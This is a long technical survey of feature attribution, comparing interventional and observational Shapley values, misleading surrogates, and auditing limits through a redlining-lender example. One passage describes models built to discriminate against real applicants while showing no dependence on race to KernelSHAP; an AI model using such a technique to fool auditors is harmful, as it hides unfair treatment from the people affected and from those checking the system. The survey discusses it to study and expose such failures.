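Frye and colleagues put the objection in its most general form. When features are tied together in the data, many different functions give identical outputs on every real case. Observational values are the same for all of these functions, while interventional values can differ. The lender shows this clearly if everyone in B has a low income and everyone in A has a high one. Four different rules then make exactly the same decisions about real applicants. For a low earner in B the attributions are:

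| Rule | Interventional: zip, income | Observational: zip, income |
|---|---|---|
| Deny anyone in B | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Deny anyone with a low income | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Deny anyone to whom either applies | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Deny only those to whom both apply | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Only the interventional values distinguish a rule about zip code from a rule about income, and an applicant deciding whether to move house or earn more needs to know which rule the lender uses. Supporters of observational values can say that the two models are the same for all practical purposes and ought to have the same explanation, but the models stop agreeing once a low earner moves to zip code A.

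Off-distribution inputs can also spoil explanations of models that work perfectly. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector identified every outlier correctly. A good explanation should give its five largest attributions to those five features, but a quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do so at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. Observational explanations failed much less often. The interventional method probably did worse because filling in features at random breaks the pattern, so it compares each outlier with artificial points that are themselves outliers.

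A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. Slack et al., cited by both Kumar et al. and Taufiq et al., built models that discriminate against real people but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. KernelSHAP can then attribute nothing to race even though race determines the output for every real applicant. This failure is more serious than the forest's because here the interventional explanation misses something the model relies on in practice.

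### Faults on both sides

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". They accept the objection about off-distribution inputs and add an example where it is unavoidable. If an engineer creates a feature x₃ = x₁x₂, drawing x₃ independently of x₁ and x₂ will almost always break the equation.

Computing observational values exactly for d features would require 2ᵈ distributions, one for each set of known features. With 30 features that is over a billion, so analysts have to model the data as well as the lender's program, and errors in the data model end up in the explanation.

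Observational values also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the lender's records list income twice, once per month and once per year, while the model still uses only zip code. With both columns as players, the observational method gives the low earner in B about 0.13 for each income column. Income's total rises from 0.20 to 0.27 and zip code's share falls from 0.30 to 0.23, though the model and the applicants are unchanged. As Kumar and colleagues point out, two fairness audits of the same function could disagree just because one included a redundant column. Interventional values remain at 0.5 for zip code and zero for the rest.

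Kumar and colleagues conclude from these and other problems that Shapley values are suitable only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluding that observational and interventional Shapley values are useful for different purposes. Lundberg and Lee, who had introduced SHAP with the observational definition, co-wrote the paper.

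"True to the Model or True to the Data?" gives a bank and a cancer laboratory as examples. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, so the bank's explanation should be true to the model and use interventional values. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug cares little about the particular model. Many models that use different genes may predict equally well, and a model that uses only one gene from a correlated group may use the wrong one. Observational values spread the credit over the whole group, which gives the laboratory a better list of candidates to test. In the paper's experiments, the recommended kind of value did better in each case.

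A result from Frye and colleagues supports this division, although they present it as an argument for observational values. As a model approaches the best possible predictor, its observational value function approaches p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the known features. This probability does not depend on the model, so in the limit the attributions describe how the features predict the outcome in the data. The biologist wants that description, but it is a poor answer for someone asking how the bank's model works.

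Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for "most applications of explainable AI", since the aim is usually to explain the model itself, as it is for the lender.

### Looking for a proxy

Observational values may have an advantage in lending when the model does not receive applicants' race. The interventional value for race is then always zero, even if the model relies on a close proxy for it. An analyst who has the applicants' race on record can still compute an observational value for it.

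We can add race to the lender example, again assuming that minority applicants in each zip code have the same mix of incomes as other applicants. For a low-earning minority applicant in B, the observational attributions are about 0.23 for zip code, 0.16 for income and 0.11 for race. The model does not use race as an input, but the attribution to race correctly indicates that its decisions are related to race. Chen and colleagues suggest using observational values to detect hidden dependence on an excluded feature, though they note that simpler methods such as correlation analysis can also find proxies.

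Frye and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an interventional attribution of zero can hide a bias the model still has. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained a second version with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5 per cent of the data, and their observational attributions were similar, but the interventional attribution to sex dropped to zero in the second.

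But the zero correctly reflects that the second version no longer responds to the sex field. It would mislead only someone who took it as proof that the predictions were unrelated to sex. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different senses in which a protected attribute can be irrelevant. One definition requires the output to be statistically independent of the attribute, and another requires the function not to change with it. No single attribution can test both requirements, and the redlining lender meets only the second.

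The observational Shapley value for race is also hard to interpret by itself. It would be nonzero if the lender used zip code, but it could be just as large if the lender used only applicants' repayment histories and these happened to correlate with race. An auditor would still have to find out which features produce the disparity, and interventional values are better for that.

Interventional values can also be used to look for proxies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that trains a second model to guess people's protected attributes from the explanations of their predictions. If it guesses better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. For the redlining lender, the interventional attribution to zip code is 0.5 for everyone in B and −0.5 for everyone in A. Guessing that applicants with positive values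 belong to the minority and that the rest do not would be right 80 per cent of the time. The lender's denial rates would also reveal this difference, but the test can also detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the outcomes balance.

### Compromises between the two

Several methods try to avoid off-distribution inputs without crediting unused features. ManifoldShap, which Taufiq and colleagues developed, intervenes on the known features but discards any input outside a chosen region Z:

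v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

In practice, Z is roughly the region where real data lie, and a classifier learns to recognise it. Two of the three researchers who proposed the method had earlier argued, alongside Janzing, for plain interventional values. They now accept that those values are too sensitive to how a model behaves outside the data, and so too easy to manipulate.

ManifoldShap depends heavily on where its user draws the boundary. If Z includes all four kinds of applicant to the redlining lender, the low earner in B gets 0.5 for zip code and 0 for income, as with interventional values. Low earners in A and high earners in B are the applicants who show which feature matters, but each group is only 5 per cent of applicants, so an analyst might leave them out as too unusual. The only low earners left would then live in B, and income would get 0.25, even more than the observational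 method gives it.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs get little weight. The method satisfies a weaker version of the Dummy axiom, under which a feature is guaranteed a value of zero only if neither the model nor the density varies with it. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. In their counterexample, x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x₁, so x₁ gets a value of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

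Another approach uses causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) starts from the observational value function but allows only orders in which causes join before their effects. If the analyst believes that zip code affects income, zip code joins first and gets the full 0.5. If the analyst believes the reverse, income gets 0.4 and zip code gets 0.1. The lender's model is identical in both cases, so the analyst needs to state the causal assumptions behind the explanation. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

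Researchers are also developing alternatives for methods that shuffle features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues (2026) propose three restricted designs that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 still give conflicting accounts of which kind of Shapley value is in common use. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write that the observational kind has become standard and set the interventional kind aside. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes the off-manifold kind as widely adopted, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses the interventional function and writes it with Pearl's do-operator. If a study says only that it used "Shapley values"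 or "SHAP", readers cannot safely assume either kind.

Observational Shapley values are becoming easier to compute. Olsen and Christensen estimated the conditional expectations with TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make predictions from a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. More precise estimates do not, however, bring observational values closer to interventional ones, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

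Gnasso demonstrates this with a model that uses x₁ and x₃ and ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Across 60 simulated datasets, x₂ was significant every time when tested with observational values, but only 5 per cent of the time with interventional values, about the rate expected by chance. Gnasso's own method estimates observational importance, but he says that neither kind is always better and that interventional values have a principled causal meaning.

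In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis, and they want studies to report it with the attributions. A lender would then state whether "income: 0.2" describes what happens when the income on the form changes or how often people with that income are refused.

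## Why a surrogate that copies a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons

If two models agree on every real case, their observational Shapley values are the same. Anything else analysts can work out from past inputs and outputs will also be the same for both models, whatever method they use, and so will any surrogate fitted to that data. The proof takes only a few lines.

### The identification argument

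Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of the data would determine it. When features always move together, the past outputs of a model do not identify which of those features the model depends on.

Let S be the set of inputs that occur in the population. Let f and g be two models that agree on every input in S but depend on different features. Past records contain only inputs from S and the outputs on them, so a lender using f and a lender using g would leave identical records. Now take any method M that turns records into a list of features. Identical records give identical lists:

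M(records from f) = M(records from g)

The correct lists differ, so M is wrong about at least one of the two lenders.

The proof holds for any number of records and any method M, whether M is a regression, a decision tree or a human analyst. It also covers methods that guess at random. If M gives the correct list for f with probability p, it gives the correct list for g with probability at most 1 − p, so it errs at least half the time for one of the lenders.

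Two different functions that agree on all of S must differ somewhere outside it. When zip code and income are perfectly correlated, the zip code rule and the income rule agree on S. They differ only for high earners in B and low earners in A, who do not occur under that correlation. The difference starts to matter when someone moves house or gets a raise, which can put them in one of those groups.

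More data can help if the features usually move together but occasionally don't. Suppose f and g give different outputs for a share ε of the population. The chance that n randomly chosen records include none of these cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If f and g differ on one applicant in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 records include no such applicant, and almost no chance that 10,000 records include none. If ε is zero, the chance is 100 per cent for any n, so more data doesn't help.

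Knowledge from outside the records can also settle the question. For example, if the application form had no field for income, we could rule out the income rule.

### Two theorems about misleading surrogates

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) apply this reasoning to people deciding whether to trust a model. They divide features into those that users want a model to use (desired), those that users object to (prohibited) and those that users are indifferent to. They assume that a user trusts a model if its explanation includes the desired features, omits the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity. They call an explanation "potentially misleading" if the user would decide differently after seeing the model itself.

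A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still be misleading, as one theorem proves using an example with two features. The feature x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model returns 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate returns 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. They agree on every input that occurs, but on (1, −1), which never occurs, the surrogate returns 1 and the model returns 0. A user who prohibits the use of x₂ and wants x₁ used would accept the surrogate and reject the model.

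This definition concerns trust, so it leaves out unfaithful explanations that don't affect whether users accept the model, such as those from a surrogate that replaces one unobjectionable feature with another. It does cover explanations that make a model look worse than it is. If a surrogate uses race to explain a model that doesn't, users might reject a model they would otherwise have accepted.

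The other theorem covers features that are only partly interchangeable. Let L(F, G) be the share of cases on which F and G disagree, so that a surrogate's fidelity is 1 − L. Call a model or surrogate acceptable if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. If B is a model that users would reject and E₊ is an acceptable surrogate, chosen as described below, then

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

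If the right-hand side is no larger than the error users will tolerate, E₊ is potentially misleading. The terms are easier to follow with the original lender, treating zip code as prohibited and income as desired:

| Term | What it measures | Value for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| L(E, B) | Error of E, the best surrogate for B when it may use any feature | 0 |
| ε_R | Disagreement between B and B₊, the best acceptable model, however complicated | 0.10 |
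| ε_A | Extra error of E₊, the best acceptable surrogate for B₊, compared with E′, the best surrogate of any kind for B₊ | 0 |
| Right-hand side | Largest possible error of E₊ as a surrogate for B | 0.20 |

(The paper's definition of ε_A subtracts the two errors in the opposite order, which would make it negative.)

The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. Disagreement therefore obeys the triangle inequality:

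L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R

L(E₊, B₊) = L(E′, B₊) + ε_A

L(E′, B₊) ≤ L(E, B₊) ≤ L(E, B) + ε_R

The last line starts from the fact that E′ is the best surrogate for B₊, so E cannot be better. Combining the lines gives the bound, which includes the restriction error ε_R twice because the argument goes from B to B₊ and back.

For the lender, E₊ is the income rule, which is wrong for 10 per cent of applicants, below the 20 per cent the bound allows. A user who tolerates 10 per cent error would accept it, even though the theorem guarantees a misleading surrogate only for users who tolerate 20. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so misleading surrogates can exist even when the condition isn't met.

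Other features can replace a prohibited feature in a surrogate if they reconstruct its effect on the output. They need not reveal which of 1,000 zip codes an applicant lives in, as long as they reveal whether the model denies people there. To check whether they do, an analyst can train the most accurate model possible to predict the lender's decisions without zip code. If its accuracy never gets above 90 per cent, a simple surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity is probably using zip code. If its accuracy gets close to 100 per cent, a surrogate's high fidelity doesn't show whether the lender uses zip code. Using real data, Lakkaraju and Bastani built surrogates with and without race and gender for a bail model that used both, and all had fidelities between 97 and 99 per cent.

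### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin makes the broader claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that people still need alongside the model must therefore be inaccurate somewhere.

This is a good argument against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but it does not apply to a true statement about part of the model's behavior. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one kind of partial statement, the abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of a case's feature values that guarantees the same output whatever the other features are. For a low earner in B, living in B is an abductive explanation of the denial, because the lender denies everyone there. Having a low income is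 not one, because the lender approves low earners in A. An abductive explanation can be exactly right without reproducing the rest of the model, although finding one requires a proof that covers every possible input.

Rudin also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. But the 90 per cent measures agreement on outputs, and the share of wrong reasons can be much higher or lower. The income rule agrees with the lender on 90 per cent of applicants. It denies 450 of the 500 people the lender denies, and gives the wrong reason for all 450. By contrast, suppose a lender denies anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, while a surrogate sets the limit at 45 per cent. If a tenth of applicants fall between the two limits,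 this surrogate also agrees with the lender 90 per cent of the time, but it uses the right feature and is only slightly wrong about the threshold.

The disagreements are also the easiest errors to catch, because a lender that has both outputs for every applicant can withhold the explanation whenever they differ. For the income rule, that would leave 900 applicants for whom the rule matches all the lender's decisions but still gives false reasons for them. Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate with nearly identical outputs may use completely different features, is therefore more serious, and she also considers it more important.

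Rudin's proposal to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" makes the claim about them true. A surrogate may correctly show that the model denies 90 per cent of low earners, even if it is false that the model denied you because of your low income. The term suits LIME less well, since LIME tests how the model responds to altered inputs. A new name may also have little effect on readers. People in Lakkaraju and Bastani's user study trusted misleading explanations despite a warning that they were only correlational.

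### Using a model that people can read

Rudin's main remedy is to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. These models are restricted to forms whose calculations people can follow, such as a short rule list or a scoring system that adds up a few points. This removes the identification problem for anyone who can see the model, because they can read which features it uses instead of inferring them from its outputs.

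Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, which is the usual objection to simple models. When the data are structured and well prepared, with meaningful features, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm. She also cites a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

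The optimisation survey agrees that interpretable models are preferable where possible, but reports that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks and that many situations need explanations after the fact. Rudin accepts that some applications might require a black box, though she had not come across one. The disagreement is partly about how often real problems resemble her examples. A lender can check this for its own data by training both an interpretable model and a black box.

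Hybrid models are a compromise in which a rule list decides the cases it covers and a black box decides the rest. For the covered cases, the rule is both the decision process and the explanation, so the two cannot differ. The black box's cases are as hard to explain as before.

Rudin's remedy also depends on the owner's willingness to disclose the model. Even a three-line rule is a black box to a lender's applicants if the lender refuses to publish it. Companies can profit from keeping a model secret, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this obstacle.

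### Surrogates that equal the model everywhere

Another reply to Rudin is to require the surrogate to match the model exactly. The survey distinguishes ordinary surrogates, which are checked on a finite set of cases, from "faithful surrogates", whose output g(x) equals the model's output f(x) for every x in a chosen domain. Vidal and Schiffer's born-again trees are faithful surrogates for random forests and boosted trees. Each tree in such a model compares features with thresholds, and together the thresholds divide the input space into boxes within which the model's output is constant. The algorithm searches for the smallest single decision tree that matches the model's output in every box.

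If the domain includes every combination of feature values, this tree also uses exactly the features the model depends on, which meets Fiddler Labs' standard. It must use every feature that affects the model's output, or it could not reproduce that feature's effect. It cannot split on a feature the model ignores, because fixing that feature at any one value would remove the split without changing any output. The result would be a smaller tree, but this tree is already the smallest.

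Born-again trees are a counterexample to the claim that every explanation must be wrong. Rudin answers that a model with an exact explanation was interpretable to begin with. That is fair when the exact tree is short, but the smallest exact tree can be far too large to read, just as an exact rule for a lender with 1,000 zip codes may have to list 500 of them.

Exactness can also require a lot of computation. The survey reports that even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. A related method for shrinking ensembles shows that the work can be manageable in practice. It finds a smaller ensemble that agrees with the original on the inputs checked so far, searches for an input on which they differ, adds that input to the list and tries again. When the search proves that no such input exists, the two are equivalent.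 Both methods need full access to the model.

To save effort or get a simpler result, researchers sometimes require the surrogate to equal the model only on plausible inputs, such as those close to real data. This brings back the ambiguity, as a narrow region does with ManifoldShap. If an analyst excludes high earners in B and low earners in A as implausible, a tree that splits only on income equals the zip code model on every remaining input and is just as small as the correct tree. A guarantee of exact equality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers.

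### Accounting only for what has been observed

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) defend surrogates without claiming that they reveal a model's "true reasoning". They draw on constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory need only be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits the observable facts, and need not be true about things nobody can observe. They take this to mean that a surrogate must agree with the model on every recorded case and must be revised after any mismatch. Meeting this standard does not guarantee that the surrogate will match behaviour nobody has observed.

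The idea was tested on a neural network that predicts the age group of abalone, a shellfish, from seven measurements. The surrogate consists of rules that give ranges for up to three measurements. It needed updates on 187 of the 4,177 cases and ended with 20 rules that matched the network on every case.

This standard is stricter than the usual one, which allows surrogates some errors on recorded cases. It also produces a record that auditors can check and reuse. But Müller and colleagues accept that several surrogates can match a model perfectly while using different logic, and that their standard does not show which one uses the model's logic.

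The redlining lender shows the harm this concession can do. When income and neighborhood are perfectly correlated, the income rule is empirically adequate. If an applicant from B raised her income because of that rule, she would become the first high earner there, and the lender would refuse her again. Her second refusal would show that the rule needed revising, but only after she had acted on it.

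Constructive empiricism also seems a poor fit for this question. Van Fraassen's caution concerns things people cannot observe, and withholding judgement about those may be reasonable. But whether a model depends on zip code is a fact about its outputs, which anyone who can run the model can observe by changing the zip code.

The abalone surrogate uses evidence of this kind. To narrow the choice among surrogates, Müller and colleagues recorded LIME scores for each case and built the rules from the features that LIME rated highest. LIME computed each set of scores from 5,000 altered inputs, or about 21 million in total. Müller and colleagues also provide a way to find how a case's measurements would have to change to get a different prediction. The answer comes from the nearest suitable rule and concerns an input that may never have occurred, so agreement with past cases does not support it.

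### Ranking the effects of different features

Some users only want to know which of two features matters more. Even this can be impossible to learn from observed data, as Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, proved for models that classify text. They study concepts such as the ambience described in a restaurant review. A concept's effect is the difference it makes to the model's average output when someone changes the concept in the process that produces the text:

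effect of T = E[f(X) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(X) | do(T = t)]

An explanation method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. The scores themselves need not be accurate.

Suppose a model gives higher scores to reviews that praise the ambience than to reviews that praise the service. The model may give more weight to ambience, or people who like the ambience may also tend to praise the food. A method that only compares average scores will rank ambience first either way.

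The theorem generalises this problem. Gat and colleagues call a method non-causal if its result depends only on the observed data. They show that any process that generates texts can be modified slightly so that, for some model and some pair of changes, a non-causal method ranks the effects of the changes in the wrong order. The modification adds a hidden common cause that reverses the true order of the two effects but leaves the observed texts unchanged. The method therefore returns the same ranking before and after the modification, and must be wrong in at least one case. The theorem does not show how common such errors are.

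They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals, which compare a text with a version in which only the relevant concept has changed, are always order-faithful. This guarantee depends on the altered texts matching, on average, what the change would really have produced. Someone has to specify which concepts influence which, and whatever writes the new versions has to hold the right concepts fixed. A language model that made the food sound better while rewriting the description of the ambience would undermine the guarantee.

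Gat and colleagues had a language model write versions of texts with a concept changed. They tested this method on 24 concept changes and five classifiers, and it explained the classifiers very well. They also tried matching each text with a similar real one that differs in the concept, which was up to 1,000 times faster. Matching shows that observed data can support causal explanation when someone adds causal assumptions, but the explanation then depends partly on those assumptions.

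### What querying adds

Someone who can query a model can obtain the outputs that are missing from the records. When income and zip code are perfectly correlated, four rules fit the lender's recorded decisions. If the model denies a high earner in B, that rules out the income rule and the rule that denies only low earners in B. If it then approves a low earner in A, only the zip code rule is left.

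Those two queries are enough because the lender has only four kinds of applicant. In general, queries add inputs to S, the set on which the model's outputs are known. The identification argument then applies to the larger set, so models that agree on all of it are still indistinguishable. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a tester who tried all but one would need a further assumption to infer the output on the last.

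A common assumption is that the output cannot change too abruptly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a tester who wants to know whether varying one feature over a range of width δ changes the output by at least ε or not at all. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, an effect of size ε cannot hide in an arbitrarily narrow part of the range. The chance of detecting it with n random queries is

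1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that is absent. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 per cent chance of success, and five queries detect the effect 92 per cent of the time.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten features and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate above 90 per cent. At that rate of growth, 20 features would take about 200 million. The assumption also rules out sudden jumps in the model's output, so the guarantee can cover a lender's risk score but not its yes-or-no decisions.

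Even attributions that come from interventions cannot replace these queries. Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. They proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, no test based only on these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near a given case. A model can behave in any way near an applicant and still produce the same attribution, because its behaviour far from the applicant can compensate. Querying the model near the applicant avoids this problem.

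People outside the company often cannot choose the model's inputs. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of users pooling their information, with a random sample of cases, the model's decisions and a local surrogate for each. The auditor or users want to check whether each surrogate matches the model in the region it is meant to describe. Only cases in that region can help, so the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region.

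That share can be tiny when there are many features. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. With d features, a linear surrogate for a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. For 20 features, that maximum coverage is less than one case in a billion. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even a successful audit would establish only that the surrogate matches the model's outputs, and they note that a surrogate could pass and still mislead.

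Explanations may reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) reports discouraging worst-case query counts, but in its experiments every type of explanation studied cut the average count significantly. The paper leaves open how well this works when the explanations are approximate or incorrect, as a surrogate's may be.

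## Experiments on tabular models

Proofs show that an explanation can assign importance to a feature the model ignores. Experiments can help measure what the proofs do not, which is how often this happens in practice and how large the errors are. Most use tabular data, in which each row is a person or case and each column is a feature. Nobody knows the right explanation of an opaque model in advance, so researchers often test explanation methods on models whose formulas they know, or plant flaws in a model and check whether an auditor finds them.

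### Models with known formulas

In a linear model, each feature contributes a separate term to the output. The difference between one case's output and the average output is the sum of these terms:

f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σ αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

Here αⱼ is the weight of feature j. Janzing and colleagues treated each term as the correct attribution for its feature and measured how far interventional and observational Shapley values differed from it. They computed the interventional values with the SHAP package and the observational values with SHAPR, which is based on the work of Aas and colleagues.

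Their first models had three correlated features, one with a weight of zero and two with random weights. The team ran the test 1,000 times with new weights and correlations, then repeated it with ten features, three of which had zero weight. They also tested real data, using 10,299 samples of smartphone sensor readings from people doing everyday activities. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Interventional values came closer to the correct attributions. In the simulations, they were most precise for the features with zero weight. The paper presents the errors only as histograms, without averages.

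As in the work of Aas and colleagues, the result of this comparison depends largely on which answer counts as correct. The terms used as the correct answer are themselves the interventional Shapley values, so the interventional method could only go wrong through sampling error. But the experiment shows that the two methods disagree on ordinary sensor data, not only in artificial examples with two identical bits.

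Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran a similar test on models that add up curved functions of the features. When a function combined several features, as in x₁x₂, they compared its value with the sum of the explanation's attributions to those features. They scored explanations by cosine distance, which is 0 when the attributions are in the right proportions and 1 when they are unrelated to the true contributions.

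| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS defendants, additive model | 0.000 | not run | 0.781 |
| COMPAS defendants, neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.062 |
| Home-equity credit, additive model | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 |
| Home-equity credit, neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 |

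SHAP's near-perfect scores again partly reflect the definition, because interventional values recover the terms of an additive model exactly, apart from sampling error. LIME's poor scores may also partly reflect the definition, because LIME reports slopes, which the researchers multiplied by the feature's value to get a contribution. For the term x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so even a perfect slope would give a contribution of 2, when the term's value is 1.

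Carmichael and Scheirer also tested the methods on about 2,000 artificial formulas. All the methods, including SHAP, gave less accurate explanations as the formulas gained features and interactions. Neural networks in practical use usually have more interactions than these formulas, so the researchers expect the methods to do no better on them.

One of their comparisons is relevant to surrogates because it scores each explanation method on how well it predicts the model's output as well as on its attributions. The prediction is the sum of the attributions in an explanation. The rank correlation between the two scores varied from 0.2 for the additive credit model to 1.0 for the neural network on the COMPAS data. These correlations are rough because each compares only four or five methods, but they give no reason to assume that the method that best predicts a model's outputs also gives the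 best account of its features.

### Body mass index in a mortality model

Chen and colleagues gave a clear real-world example of a feature getting credit even though the model never received it. Using data on 25,535 people from an American health survey, they trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years. The model received age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI).

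The model did not use BMI, so BMI's interventional Shapley value was zero for everyone. The observational values for the four features the model did use were similar to the interventional ones until the researchers added BMI to the list of features to explain. BMI then received credit because it correlates with the other features, and their importance fell, even though the model had not changed.

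Losing weight could affect this model's prediction only through the features the model receives, such as waist circumference. The model gives waist circumference a negative coefficient, so a smaller waist would raise the predicted risk. That would be terrible medical advice, but someone checking the model would want to know about it. A reader who took the observational values for the model's mechanism might instead conclude that losing weight would lower the predicted risk.

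### Loan applicants and cancer genes

Chen and colleagues argued that each kind of Shapley value suits a different purpose, and tested this with one experiment on loans and another on genes. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time from the top. Predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

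The interventional ranking was bound to do better here. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly the feature's interventional attribution, and no other ranking can lower them faster. The experiment shows that the difference is large on real loan data, where the observational ranking uses some of the ten changes on features that barely affect the score. It does not show that applicants could make these changes (age was one of the features) or that making them would reduce actual defaults.

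The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The team picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of those 40 plus some noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. At every cutoff in the ranking, the top genes by observational value included more of the 40 than the top genes by interventional value, which supports using observational values as a guide to biology.

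The researchers repeated the experiment with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, and found that interventional values recovered the causal genes about as well as the observational values had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. A laboratory that chooses a suitable model can therefore get a good list of candidate genes from an explanation that is also faithful to that model.

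Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional values by default for tree models of tabular data. They suggest also discussing observational values when a correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

Without a known answer, the choice is harder to test. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including both of these kinds, on five datasets about credit, income, maternal health and fraud. It used indirect measures, such as how quickly a model becomes uncertain as its supposedly most important features are removed. No version did best on every measure. Versions that attributed most of the output to a few features did well on some tests but changed more when the input was slightly altered. Tests that remove features also have to replace them with something, and the choice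 of replacement is what distinguishes the Shapley versions from one another.

### A close copy that predicts poorly

*Faithful to What?*, by Jackson Eshbaugh, shows how far a surrogate's fidelity can differ from its accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and measured fidelity as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X))

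The surrogate scored 0.92 for the share of the variation in the network's outputs that it reproduced, where a perfect copy scores 1 and a constant scores at most 0. On the same kind of scale for actual insurance costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67.

A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs does worse than a linear formula fitted to the costs, even though the network is the better model, because the surrogate copies errors from the network. When both are fitted by least squares to the same cases, the difference between them is the linear formula that best fits the network's errors.

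The low score is a good reason not to use the surrogate to predict costs, or to treat its weights as facts about what makes care expensive. It is not evidence against the surrogate as a description of the network, since a good copy should reproduce the network's errors. But the fidelity of 0.92 doesn't show that the surrogate is faithful either, because the experiment did not check which features the network depends on.

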